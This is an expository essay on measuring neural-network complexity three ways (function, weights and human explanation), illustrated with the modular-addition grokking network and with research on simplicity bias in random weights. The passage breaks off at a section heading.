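# Three complexities of a neural network: its function, its weights and a human explanation of it

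## Three measures: the function, the weights and the explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a neuron as a unit that multiplies each number it receives by a factor, adds up the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed activation function, which works roughly like a threshold. The factors, and usually the constants too, are called the weights. The architecture is the fixed plan of how many neurons there are, how they connect and which activation function they use. An architecture with its weights filled in is a finite object. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026) treats it as a graph with numbers attached, which can be written as a string of zeros and ones.

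The weights start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them automatically. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. For each weight, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, all of which can be inspected, yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how it worked. Whether such a network is simple depends on what one measures. The function it computes may have a short program, its weights may compress into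 few bits, or a person may be able to follow a short explanation of how it works. Simplicity by one of these measures only sometimes implies simplicity by another.

### The function

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a single object contains. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it, to a first approximation, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then halts. A row of ten thousand 1s has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The first n binary digits of π look patternless, but a fixed program can print them given n, and specifying n takes only about log n bits. Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are few short programs. In any programming language, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the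 string.

A function turns into a string once its inputs are finite in number: list the outputs in a fixed order. With twenty yes/no inputs and one yes/no output the list is 2²⁰ bits long, about a million, and a function drawn at random from all the possible ones almost certainly needs a program of about that length. "Yes if an even number of the inputs are yes" needs one line. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, writes the general definition as

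$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,x) = f(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\},$$

where p is a program, |p| its length in bits and U a fixed computer that runs it. When f is the input-output function of a network, K(f) is the network's function complexity. The weights appear nowhere in it. Two networks with the same outputs have the same function complexity, however different their insides.

The choice of programming language shifts K by at most a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi argue that a Java compiler written in LISP, combined with the shortest Java program for an object, is a LISP program for the same object. The object's LISP complexity therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which does not depend on the object. This guarantee is less useful when there is only one object to measure, because somebody could design a language with a one-symbol command that runs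 one particular network. The network would have a complexity of one symbol in that language, though the compiler into any ordinary language would have to contain the whole network. Grünwald and Vitányi regard a claim that some object has complexity b, on its own, as not very meaningful. The constant hardly matters for a network with billions of bits of weights and an everyday language, but for a toy network it can be larger than the complexity being measured.

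No program computes K for every string. The proof makes Berry's paradox rigorous by using programs in place of verbal descriptions. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the paradox as the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which describes that number in nineteen syllables. Suppose some program did compute K. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order, compute K of each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. This second program consists of the first, a loop and the number m, so its length grows only as log m. For large enough m it is shorter than m bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than m bits can print, which is a contradiction.

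Kolmogorov complexity can be estimated from above. The procedure in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) runs every program up to roughly the length of the string for t steps, keeps the shortest one that has printed the string, and repeats with a larger t. The length of that program is the estimate. It never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with the right output. No computable procedure approaches the true value from below. In practice, people run a file compressor such as gzip and use the size of the result. Treating that size as close to the true value assumes, as Vitányi says, that the data contain no concealed mathematical constructs like π and mostly have regularities of the kind a good compressor finds. Running a compressor doesn't show whether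 a given set of weights meets that condition. A short program for a network's function therefore shows that the function is simple, but there is no general way to show that a function is not simple.

### The weights

A crude first estimate of the complexity of a network's weights is the size of the file that stores them, which is the number of weights times the bits per weight. This is usually far too high. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out that the weights retain random residue from their starting values and from the randomness of training, which a lossless compressor cannot shrink. No general method separates this residue from what the network has learned. They therefore allow the weights to be replaced by any others whose loss differs from the original's by less than a tolerance ε, and the quantity of interest is the smallest size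 to which any such replacement can be compressed. On the small networks they studied, this gave compression 30 to 40 times better than naive methods.

Weight complexity is the number of bits needed to specify the weights, given the architecture, without raising the loss by more than a stated tolerance. Networks with the same loss can differ in weight complexity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network can reach a given loss by memorising its examples, which uses a large share of the weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few.

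Urdshals and colleagues put a number on it in two ways. The practical way, which they tried on language models, is to compress harder and harder until the loss has risen by ε and see how far one got. The theoretical way turns volume into bits. Let Vol(W) be the volume of the whole space of weight settings, and V(ε) the volume of those settings whose output probabilities lie within ε of the ones to be described. The code length is then

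$$\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V(\varepsilon)}.$$

If a weight can range from −1 to 1 and any value inside a window of width 1/4 will do, the window covers an eighth of the range, so three bits are enough to specify it. A hundred weights that each need their own such window need 300 bits in total, while a weight that can take any value without affecting the outputs needs none. When the tolerance ε is small, halving it adds roughly λ bits, where λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks as ε does.

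The definition has a loophole if any program may serve as the code for the weights. Take the shortest program for f and add an instruction to go through every setting of the weights in this architecture, in order, and stop at the first one whose outputs agree with f. With finite precision and finitely many inputs, the search ends. The resulting program describes weights with exactly the right outputs and is only a constant longer than K(f), so weight complexity is the same as function complexity up to a constant. It becomes a separate quantity because the codes people actually use are more limited. They round the weights, factor them into smaller matrices, run a standard compressor on them or estimate a volume. None of them searches all possible networks for a simpler one, and for any network of interest that search would take too long to finish in practice.

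### The explanation

Explanation length is the length of the shortest account from which a specified human reader, with limited time and memory, can work out what the network does and how. Like the limits on the code, the limits on the reader keep the measure from collapsing. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, observe that the source code and weights of an openly released model are already a complete explanation in a formal sense, since a fixed procedure can recompute every output from them. A tireless reader with unlimited paper could do the same. Suzuki and Wang calculate that an actual person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion weights, very small by 2026 standards, comes to 28 billion bits when each weight takes only four, so just reading the digits would take seven years,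 before any time spent understanding them. The record for reciting π from memory is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

An explanation's written length is only part of its complexity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that the complexity also depends on the user's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. The paper divides it into the complexity of describing a model's parts and wiring, which depends only on the model, and the complexity of connecting those parts to concepts the reader already has. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, a decomposition into fewer and stranger parts is shorter to write down but harder to follow. The paper also distinguishes an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. The definition of explanation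 length requires matching steps because it includes the words "and how".

We also need to state the task and the permitted error. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) gives an unusually explicit example, although its reader is a language model rather than a person. The language model gets the weights of a network and a tool for running code. The network uses 20 inputs to predict whether a patient with a certain kind of bleeding around the brain will die within a month. The language model must explain what the network computes and write a simple formula that reproduces its predictions as closely as possible. The error is the difference between the formula's predictions and the network's. The shortest sufficient explanation would be different if the language model had no code tool, or if it only had to say which input matters most.

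Compressing a network's weights, even heavily, does not necessarily produce an explanation of it. Lillicrap and Kording noted in 2019 that networks that classify everyday photographs could be shrunk to about 100,000 free parameters, but in their view the shrunken networks were not human-understandable in any meaningful sense. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input, and it acknowledges that these are only a proxy for the goal, a short description of the computation.

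### What bounds what

Architecture plus weights is a program. A fixed piece of code that contains the architecture unpacks the weights, takes an input and computes the output. So, for any code that preserves the outputs exactly,

$$K(f) \le (\text{bits for the weights}) + c,$$

where c covers the architecture and the unpacking and does not depend on what the weights are. Given that a hundred lines can define an architecture, c is often small next to the weights.

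Weights that keep the loss within ε need not compute f. Even at ε = 0, two networks with equal loss can disagree on inputs outside the data or make different mistakes on the data. The bound therefore has to use the same tolerance on both sides. Let $K_\varepsilon(f)$ be the complexity of the simplest function whose loss is within ε of that of f, and let $W_\varepsilon$ be the weight complexity at the same tolerance. Then $K_\varepsilon(f) \le W_\varepsilon + c$. Since f itself is one of the candidates, $K_\varepsilon(f)$ is never more than K(f), and it can be much smaller.

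The same reasoning applies to explanations. If a fixed procedure can recompute every output from an explanation, then the explanation and the procedure together are a program for f, so K(f) is at most the sum of their lengths. Rao makes the equivalent point that any explanation appreciably simpler than the network's function must give a wrong output on at least one input, because otherwise it would provide a program for f shorter than K(f).

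The added constant is not small when the reader is human, because it includes all the knowledge the reader brings to the explanation. "It returns the capital of whichever country you name" is a short sentence, but a program that acts on it needs a table of countries and their capitals. So if an expert can explain a network in one sentence, we can't conclude that its function has low complexity until we have also counted the expert's knowledge.

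The floor is lower for approximate explanations. Rao defines it as the complexity of the simplest function within an error δ of f, which never rises as δ grows. Rao also claims that every simplification must have some error, and extends this claim from worst-case error to average error over some distribution of inputs. The extended claim is false. A function can answer "no" on every input that ever occurs and behave erratically on the rest. Its complexity can be arbitrarily high, but the explanation "always no" has zero average error over the inputs that occur. Since people nearly always judge networks on data that do occur, the floor that matters in practice may be well below K(f).

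Suzuki and Wang try to raise the lower bound on the explanation's length again by tying it to the task. Given a complete account of the probabilities a network assigns to its possible outputs on some input, the correct output can be encoded in about −log Q bits, where Q is the probability the network gives it. The account and the code together are a program for the correct output. So the length of the account plus the network's average surprise at correct answers cannot be less than the complexity of those answers given their inputs (up to logarithmic terms). Suzuki and Wang conclude that a network that performs well in a complex environment has no short, completely faithful explanation. The inequality holds, but the conclusion also requires the complexity of the correct answers to be well above the network's average surprise. If a short program could do the task well, the bound would not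 rule out a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang accept this, and also that nobody can compute the complexity in question. They hypothesize that no such program exists, based on the history of text generation, which worked poorly until there were large models.

These results show that function complexity is a lower bound on both weight complexity and explanation length, when the errors match and constants are accounted for. Either can still be high when function complexity is low. No general inequality holds between weight complexity and explanation length.

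### Three small cases

A network could take a position up to one billion and return that decimal digit of π by looking it up in its weights. Its function complexity would be tiny, because a short program can compute π and the limit adds only thirty bits. Its weights would have to hold about 3.3 bits per digit, or 3.3 billion bits, and neither rounding nor gzip would reduce that, since the digits of π look random. The explanation would take one sentence for a reader who recognises the digits. Suppose a second network stores the digits of a number nobody has seen before, generated by an equally short program. Its function complexity is almost the same as the first network's, and its weight complexity is the same. A short explanation still exists, but the reader now has to find the program, and looking at the stored digits gives little help.

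Padding also separates the measures. A short program becomes a huge file if someone appends a million lines that never run. The equivalent in a network is a bank of neurons whose outgoing connections are all zero. The weights into those neurons can take any value, so they add nothing to the complexity of the weights at any tolerance. Padding that does run is harder to deal with. Suppose the program computes an intricate quantity by two different routes and subtracts one result from the other. The difference is always zero, so the function is as simple as before. But changing any one step on either route spoils the cancellation, so every step will appear necessary when the steps are tested one at a time. Somebody who noticed that the two routes must agree could delete both, though noticing this might be easy or very hard, depending on the routes.

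A long explanation can also be easy to use. Lillicrap and Kording use noughts and crosses as their example of a task with a short explanation: 255,168 games are possible, but three rules are enough to never lose. Compare a network that assigns each of 10,000 postcodes to one of 100 delivery depots for purely historical reasons. No description of this function is much shorter than the full list, so its complexity is about 66,000 bits, and the complexities of the weights and the explanation cannot be much lower. Yet any clerk can use the list, and could read all of it in a little over an hour at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. Suzuki and Wang's argument assumes that people cannot understand an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. They address long but regular text by noting that a short program could replace it, but the depot list is not regular, so no short program could replace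 it. If the list had a billion entries, a clerk could still look up any one of them, but nobody could say what the network did overall. Whether the list counts as an explanation depends on whether the reader has to look up individual entries or describe the network's overall behaviour.

### Obfuscated or merely unreadable

A network is obfuscated if a short account of its computation exists but no efficient method can recover that account from the weights. As is standard in computer science, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The definition has to apply to methods fixed in advance and a whole family of networks of growing size, because for any single network, a program could quickly print a stored copy of the right account. Cryptographers deliberately try to build programs that are obfuscated in this sense.

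Calling a network unreadable means only that nobody has explained it yet, which is all that Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019. They allowed that people might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly, but also that some networks might have no compact description, because most of what a capable network stores comes from a world full of arbitrary detail. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. A network that stores millions of such facts may be like the depot list, with nothing hidden in it but no short description.

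In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Seiller argues that the full sequence of weight matrices specifies a computation but is not informative as an algorithm, because an algorithm should be succinct and intelligible. A counting argument like the one for strings then shows that the share of programs of a given size that have a much shorter algorithm tends to zero as that size grows. This is less conclusive for trained networks, because the argument counts all programs equally and training does not draw weights at random. The argument also assumes a fixed procedure for rebuilding the program from the algorithm. Under that assumption, noise in the spare weights could be enough to class a network as having no succinct algorithm, even if everything it does with the remaining weights is simple.

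When people fail to explain a network, it may be obfuscated, it may have no short account, or it may have one that a better method would find. These cases are hard to tell apart because K is uncomputable, so no general procedure can certify that a short account doesn't exist. Showing that one does exist is easier, at least for someone who built the network from a short program and kept the program. A network trained by gradient descent comes with no such program, so anyone who calls it obfuscated has to argue for both parts of the definition, that a short account exists and that no efficient method would find it.

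## One small network measured in all three ways

For at least one network trained by gradient descent, we have both a short program for its function and a fairly full explanation of how it works. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). This is like adding on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 70 + 60 = 130 wraps around to 17.

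The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with a single layer. It receives the two numbers as symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. An embedding table turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads combine the lists for the two inputs, 512 neurons process the result, and an output table converts it into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the network's output.

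### The function and the weights

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits, or about half that if it lists a + b and b + a as a single entry. The program "(a+b)%113" has nine characters, which is 72 bits at eight bits per character. For a program this short, the choice of programming language could easily double or triple the size, but it would still be far smaller than the table in any everyday language.

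The network has about 227,000 weights, based on the matrix dimensions given by Nanda and colleagues. About 131,000 of these lead into and out of the neurons, 66,000 belong to the attention heads, and most of the rest are in the embedding and output tables. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives a similar count, 220,000, for a nearly identical one-layer transformer with modulus 97. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up 7.3 million bits, over 80 times as much as the table and 100,000 times as much as the program.

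DeMoss and colleagues compressed networks with the same dimensions, trained on the same sum. They first replace each weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices that keeps only its strongest directions, then round the remaining numbers to a grid. If this changes the loss by less than the tolerance ε, they compress the result with bzip2, a standard compressor. An automatic search tries different amounts of thinning and rounding and keeps the smallest file. Since bzip2 alone hardly shrinks random-looking digits, a 30 to 40 times improvement over it would reduce 7.3 million bits to roughly 180,000 to 240,000.

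That is still more than twice the size of the answer table, even with the generous tolerance of ε = 1 that DeMoss and colleagues mostly used. In the usual units, a blind guess among 113 answers has a loss of 4.7, and a loss of 1 means giving the right answer a probability of about 37%. They also put their compressed sizes into a theorem that limits a network's error on new inputs in terms of its complexity and the number of training examples. With about 2,550 training examples, the file would have had to shrink to a few thousand bits for the theorem to guarantee anything, and none of the networks was that small.

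### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues explain the network by placing the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number n sits at the angle $2\pi kn/113$, so each step from n to n + 1 is k/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers adds their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the sum wraps around at 113 without a separate step.

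Call the angles of the two inputs α and β. The embedding table supplies the cosine and sine of each. The attention heads and neurons combine them by the school formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The output table then compares the result with the angle γ of every candidate answer:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

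This value reaches its maximum of 1 when the candidate is the correct answer. The network does the same for several frequencies at once and adds the results.

For 70 + 60 with k = 14, the angle for 70 is 14 × 70 = 980 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is eight full turns and 76 steps, or 242.1°. The angle for 60 is 156.1°. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. The first formula gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786 and the second gives 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619, which are the cosine and sine of 38.2°. The candidate 17 is also at 38.2°, so its score is 1.

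One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this problem for a circle on which neighbouring numbers sit side by side, where 12 and 14 also score highly if the answer is 13. With k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are eight away from the right answer, 17. One of them, 25, scores 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead of 17. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which peak together only at the right answer. With equal weight on each frequency, the scores for 70 + 60 are as follows.

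| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33 (and 1, which is equally far from 17 on the other side).

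The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all inputs and candidates. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula leaves out is mostly noise. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting every frequency except those five reduced it.

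The explanation a human reader needs fits on half a page. A short paragraph can cover the modulus, the circle, and the instruction to add angles and compare, for anybody who remembers some trigonometry. Specifying which five of the 56 distinct frequencies the network uses takes 22 bits. The explanation must also list five multipliers, because the network weights the frequencies unequally, from about 42 for k = 35 to about 67 for k = 42.

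The frequencies have to be read from the weights, because the task doesn't determine them. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found three or four frequencies in each, such as 40, 44 and 53. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a replication, even got different frequencies from two runs with identical settings, data and random seed, four in one run and five in the other. 575-lab attributes this to the graphics processor adding numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow over 40,000 steps. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used modulus 31, found that an alternative to the standard learning rule led to the same kind of computation spread over more frequencies.

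Half a page is enough to say what the network computes at each stage, but not how its neurons do it. A neuron adds and thresholds, but the formulas require multiplication. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons behave approximately like products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, without saying how thresholds produce them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a related network with modulus 59 and fixed attention. That network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle (or directly opposite), so the neurons have to double that angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and that this area gives the cosine and sine of the doubled angle. They judge an explanation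 by how much computation it takes to check. Theirs gives a useful limit on the neurons' error directly from the weights, without running every input.

Describing the modulus-113 network at this level of detail would take a frequency, an angle and a size for each of several hundred neurons, which comes to thousands of bits. The explanation is therefore half a page or many pages long, depending on how much of the mechanism the reader wants explained.

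The explanation also helps compress the weights. Multiplying the last two weight matrices gives a table of 113 × 512 = 57,856 numbers that connects neurons to answers. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, leaving a remainder under 0.55% of the table's overall size. This takes ten numbers per neuron instead of 113, and two are nearly enough for neurons that use a single frequency.

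### How the measures move during training

The network did not start out with this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and held out the other 8,939 for testing. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had discovered and named this delayed generalisation in *Grokking*. In their most striking example, division modulo 97, the network fitted its training data within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to master the remaining examples. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two experiments. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, for example, credits Power and colleagues with the modulus-113 network, but their network was trained on modulus 97 and had two layers and about 400,000 weights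 outside the embeddings.

Nanda and colleagues could follow the change inside the network because they knew which frequencies to look for. Until epoch 1,400, the five frequencies contributed nothing to performance on the training sums, so the network must have been memorising the sums. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric algorithm gradually replaced memorisation. Deleting the frequencies hurt training performance more and more, although test accuracy had not yet changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and test accuracy jumped. In 575-lab's replication, the first clean circle had formed by epoch 4,100 and the last by 10,300, close to the jump in test accuracy at about 10,000.

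Weight decay drove the change. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights fade unless the loss keeps pushing them back up. It is one kind of regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages large or intricate weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising and a general solution that differ in efficiency under weight decay. According to the review, this theory correctly predicted two new effects. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised slips back to memorising when further training uses too little data. Counting bits suggests why the amount of data matters. A list of 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits and grows by 6.8 bits with every further example, while the trigonometric rule stays the same size. *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation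 and Generalisation Speeds* found that a network large enough to memorise its training set doesn't necessarily grok, and that the outcome depends on how fast it memorises compared with how fast it generalises.

The compressed sizes that DeMoss and colleagues measured followed the same course, rising while the networks memorised, peaking around the time the networks had fitted the training data, and falling as they generalised. Without regularisation, the sizes rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised. *Grokking as Simplification*, by Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, had already reported compression before generalisation, using a measure based on how many linear pieces a network's function breaks into. Both groups prefer their measures to the size of the weights. DeMoss and colleagues point out that small weights can still store a lot of information in their precise values.

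How clearly the fall shows up depends on the compressor. With bzip2 alone, the curve is almost flat. With rounding but without dropping directions from the matrices, the files are about twice as large, and the rise and fall can't be seen for addition and subtraction in the networks trained with weight decay. The smallest files came from networks trained with a method that DeMoss and colleagues designed, which adds noise to the weights and penalises matrices for using many directions. Their compressor works by rounding and by dropping directions, so it was likely to do well on those networks. The result for ordinary weight decay is therefore better evidence about training in general.

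With an ideal compressor, the curve would not fall. The tolerance applies to the loss on the training sums, which is close to zero for both the memorising network and the final one. An ideal compressor could therefore replace the memorising weights with the final ones, so the smallest acceptable file is about the same size for both. The measured curve falls because a practical compressor can only thin and round the weights it is given. It tracks how much of the current solution is dispensable, which is arguably more interesting than the smallest possible file size.

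Function complexity also changes, because the network's function changes. The memorised and general solutions agree on the 3,830 training sums but disagree on most of the other 8,939. The final function has a nine-character program. Nobody has a comparably short program for the memorising network, since such a program must also reproduce thousands of wrong answers. A program could rerun the training from the same random seed and stop at epoch 1,400, if the hardware did its arithmetic in a fixed order, but this would be a poor explanation of the result.

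A program that matches a network's outputs exactly must also reproduce its mistakes. The 575-lab run with five frequencies ended at 99.84% test accuracy, or about 14 wrong answers. Listing each mistake takes roughly 20 bits, so unless the mistakes follow a pattern, an exact program for that network is several times as long as one for perfect addition. If one error in 500 sums is allowed, the nine-character program works for both the network and perfect addition.

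### Why all three come out low

By the end of training, a tiny program can compute the function, the weights compress far better than they did at the peak, and the explanation fits on half a page. The choice of task and training contributed a lot to these results. Modular addition has a short program by construction, and its circular structure has been standard mathematics for centuries, so the researchers already had suitable concepts when they found periodic patterns in the weights. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress are specific to small networks on this one task. Training also used strong weight decay, and on one view, discussed in a later section, clean cases like this are readable because of such tight constraints.

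A short program for the task does not guarantee this outcome, even in networks this small. Power and colleagues also tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which fits on one line just as addition does. Their networks failed to generalise within the training budget even when trained on 95% of the table, and in effect only memorised it. If that formula were the worked example, the target would be simple but the network would have no known short description of any kind. It is less clear whether generalisation requires regularisation. The networks that Nanda and colleagues and DeMoss and colleagues trained without it never generalised, but Power and colleagues got their million-step division result with no weight decay. Some of the networks that failed might therefore have generalised with longer training or a different procedure.

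All three measures end up low together, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the others. Separating them would take two networks that both add correctly modulo the same number, one with readable weights and one without. The closest comparison in this line of work is between small transformers that learn different methods for addition modulo 59. Some add the angles and others average the points, but both methods have short explanations.

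## The view that a simple function rules out obfuscation

Modular addition was a favourable case, because the researchers chose a task with a short program. One line of argument suggests that trained networks compute simple functions much more generally. If a network's weights are chosen at random, simple functions turn up far more often than complicated ones, because many more weight settings compute them. Training behaves much like drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw fits the training data, so it nearly always returns one of the simpler functions that fit. Concealing an elaborate computation would require an elaborate function or very finely tuned weights, and both are so rare among the possible settings that training would almost never reach them. On this view, a trained network computes something simple and contains no elaborate hidden computation.

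The first two steps come from Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Louis and colleagues, who asked why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. The step to obfuscation goes beyond that question. A University of Oxford commentary on the work mentions the complaint that networks are "black boxes", but the result it describes concerns why networks learn well, not how a given network reaches its answers.

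### Counting weight settings

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the map from each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the outputs. A function's share of weight space, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f.

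A function with a large share has to be simple, and the proof is short. Computers store weights with finitely many digits, so the number of settings is finite. A program that contains the architecture can go through all of them, work out which function each one computes, and add up the shares. It can then give every function a code word, with shorter words for larger shares, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. A good code of this kind spends about log₂(1/P(f)) bits on f, or 10 bits on a function with a share of one in a thousand. The program and the code word together describe f, so

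$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + c, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where c is the length of the program, including the architecture. Every ten bits of additional complexity lower the ceiling on a function's share about a thousandfold. This is the same conversion of volume into bits that gave a code length for the weights, except that it counts every setting that computes f, wherever it lies in weight space.

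Valle Pérez and colleagues use a more practical version, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde K$ is a computable estimate of complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The formula applies only if the map is simple compared with its outputs and many inputs share an output. It also applies to the map from RNA sequences to folded shapes and to a model that prices financial options.

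The constant c matters for small networks. With seven yes/no inputs, a complete table of outputs takes 128 bits. A program that describes a network and tallies all its weight settings is longer than that in any everyday programming language, so c is larger than every K(f) and the first inequality rules nothing out. Valle Pérez and colleagues also say the theory proves only that any bias in a map will follow the formula, not that the bias exists. For small networks, the evidence therefore has to come from experiments.

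### Experiments with random weights

Valle Pérez and colleagues began with a network small enough to tally directly. It had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes/no output. Its activation function was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions of seven such inputs, and the network can represent almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never give the same function twice. But some functions came up many times. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about once in 90 draws. If that rule holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can only show the top ten.

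Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs in a row and applying a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The measure splits the row into chunks that have not occurred before and counts them, so repetitive rows score low. All the common functions scored low. The length of the shortest logical formula for a function gave similar results, as did two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the inputs.

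They then drew 250 random settings for a four-layer convolutional network, an architecture designed for images, and recorded how each one labelled 1,000 pictures from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. Any one labelling occurs far too rarely to estimate its probability by counting, so they used a formula for infinitely wide networks instead. The more probable labellings had a lower critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely packed the boundaries between a network's answers are.

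These results left open whether networks learn well because of the bias towards simplicity or because of some other property. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) tested this by varying the strength of the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, for which the bias gets weaker as the random weights get larger. The network again had seven inputs, but now had ten layers. They drew 100 million settings of the weights for each weight size from σ = 1 to σ = 8, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights.

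The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network (σ = 1), each function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit. The two effects cancel, so random weights produce functions of every complexity about equally often. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most draws gave complex functions because there are so many more of them. By this measure, random weights do not mostly compute simple functions in either network, though any particular simple function is much more likely than any particular complex one.

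Mingard and colleagues trained the σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations, from 1,000 random starting points, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks evenly among them does no better than chance on the rest. The σ = 1 network most often found a function simpler than the target. The σ = 8 network usually found one more complex than the target, and it made many more mistakes than the σ = 1 network when the target was simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex. With more training examples, the functions that fit perfectly were close to the target in complexity.

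So a trained network's function is simple compared with the other functions that fit the data, and about as complex as the task. If the task is full of arbitrary facts, like assigning postcodes to depots, the function can still be very complex. We can conclude that a trained network computes something simple only if the task is also simple. Mingard and colleagues think the tasks in standard image collections are. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR10, larger starting weights and more layers made tanh networks worse at labelling new images. On MNIST, larger weights also made complex functions more common among random draws. These networks were too big for the full calculation done on the small network, so the evidence that the same explanation holds is that the results look similar.

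### Training as a lottery

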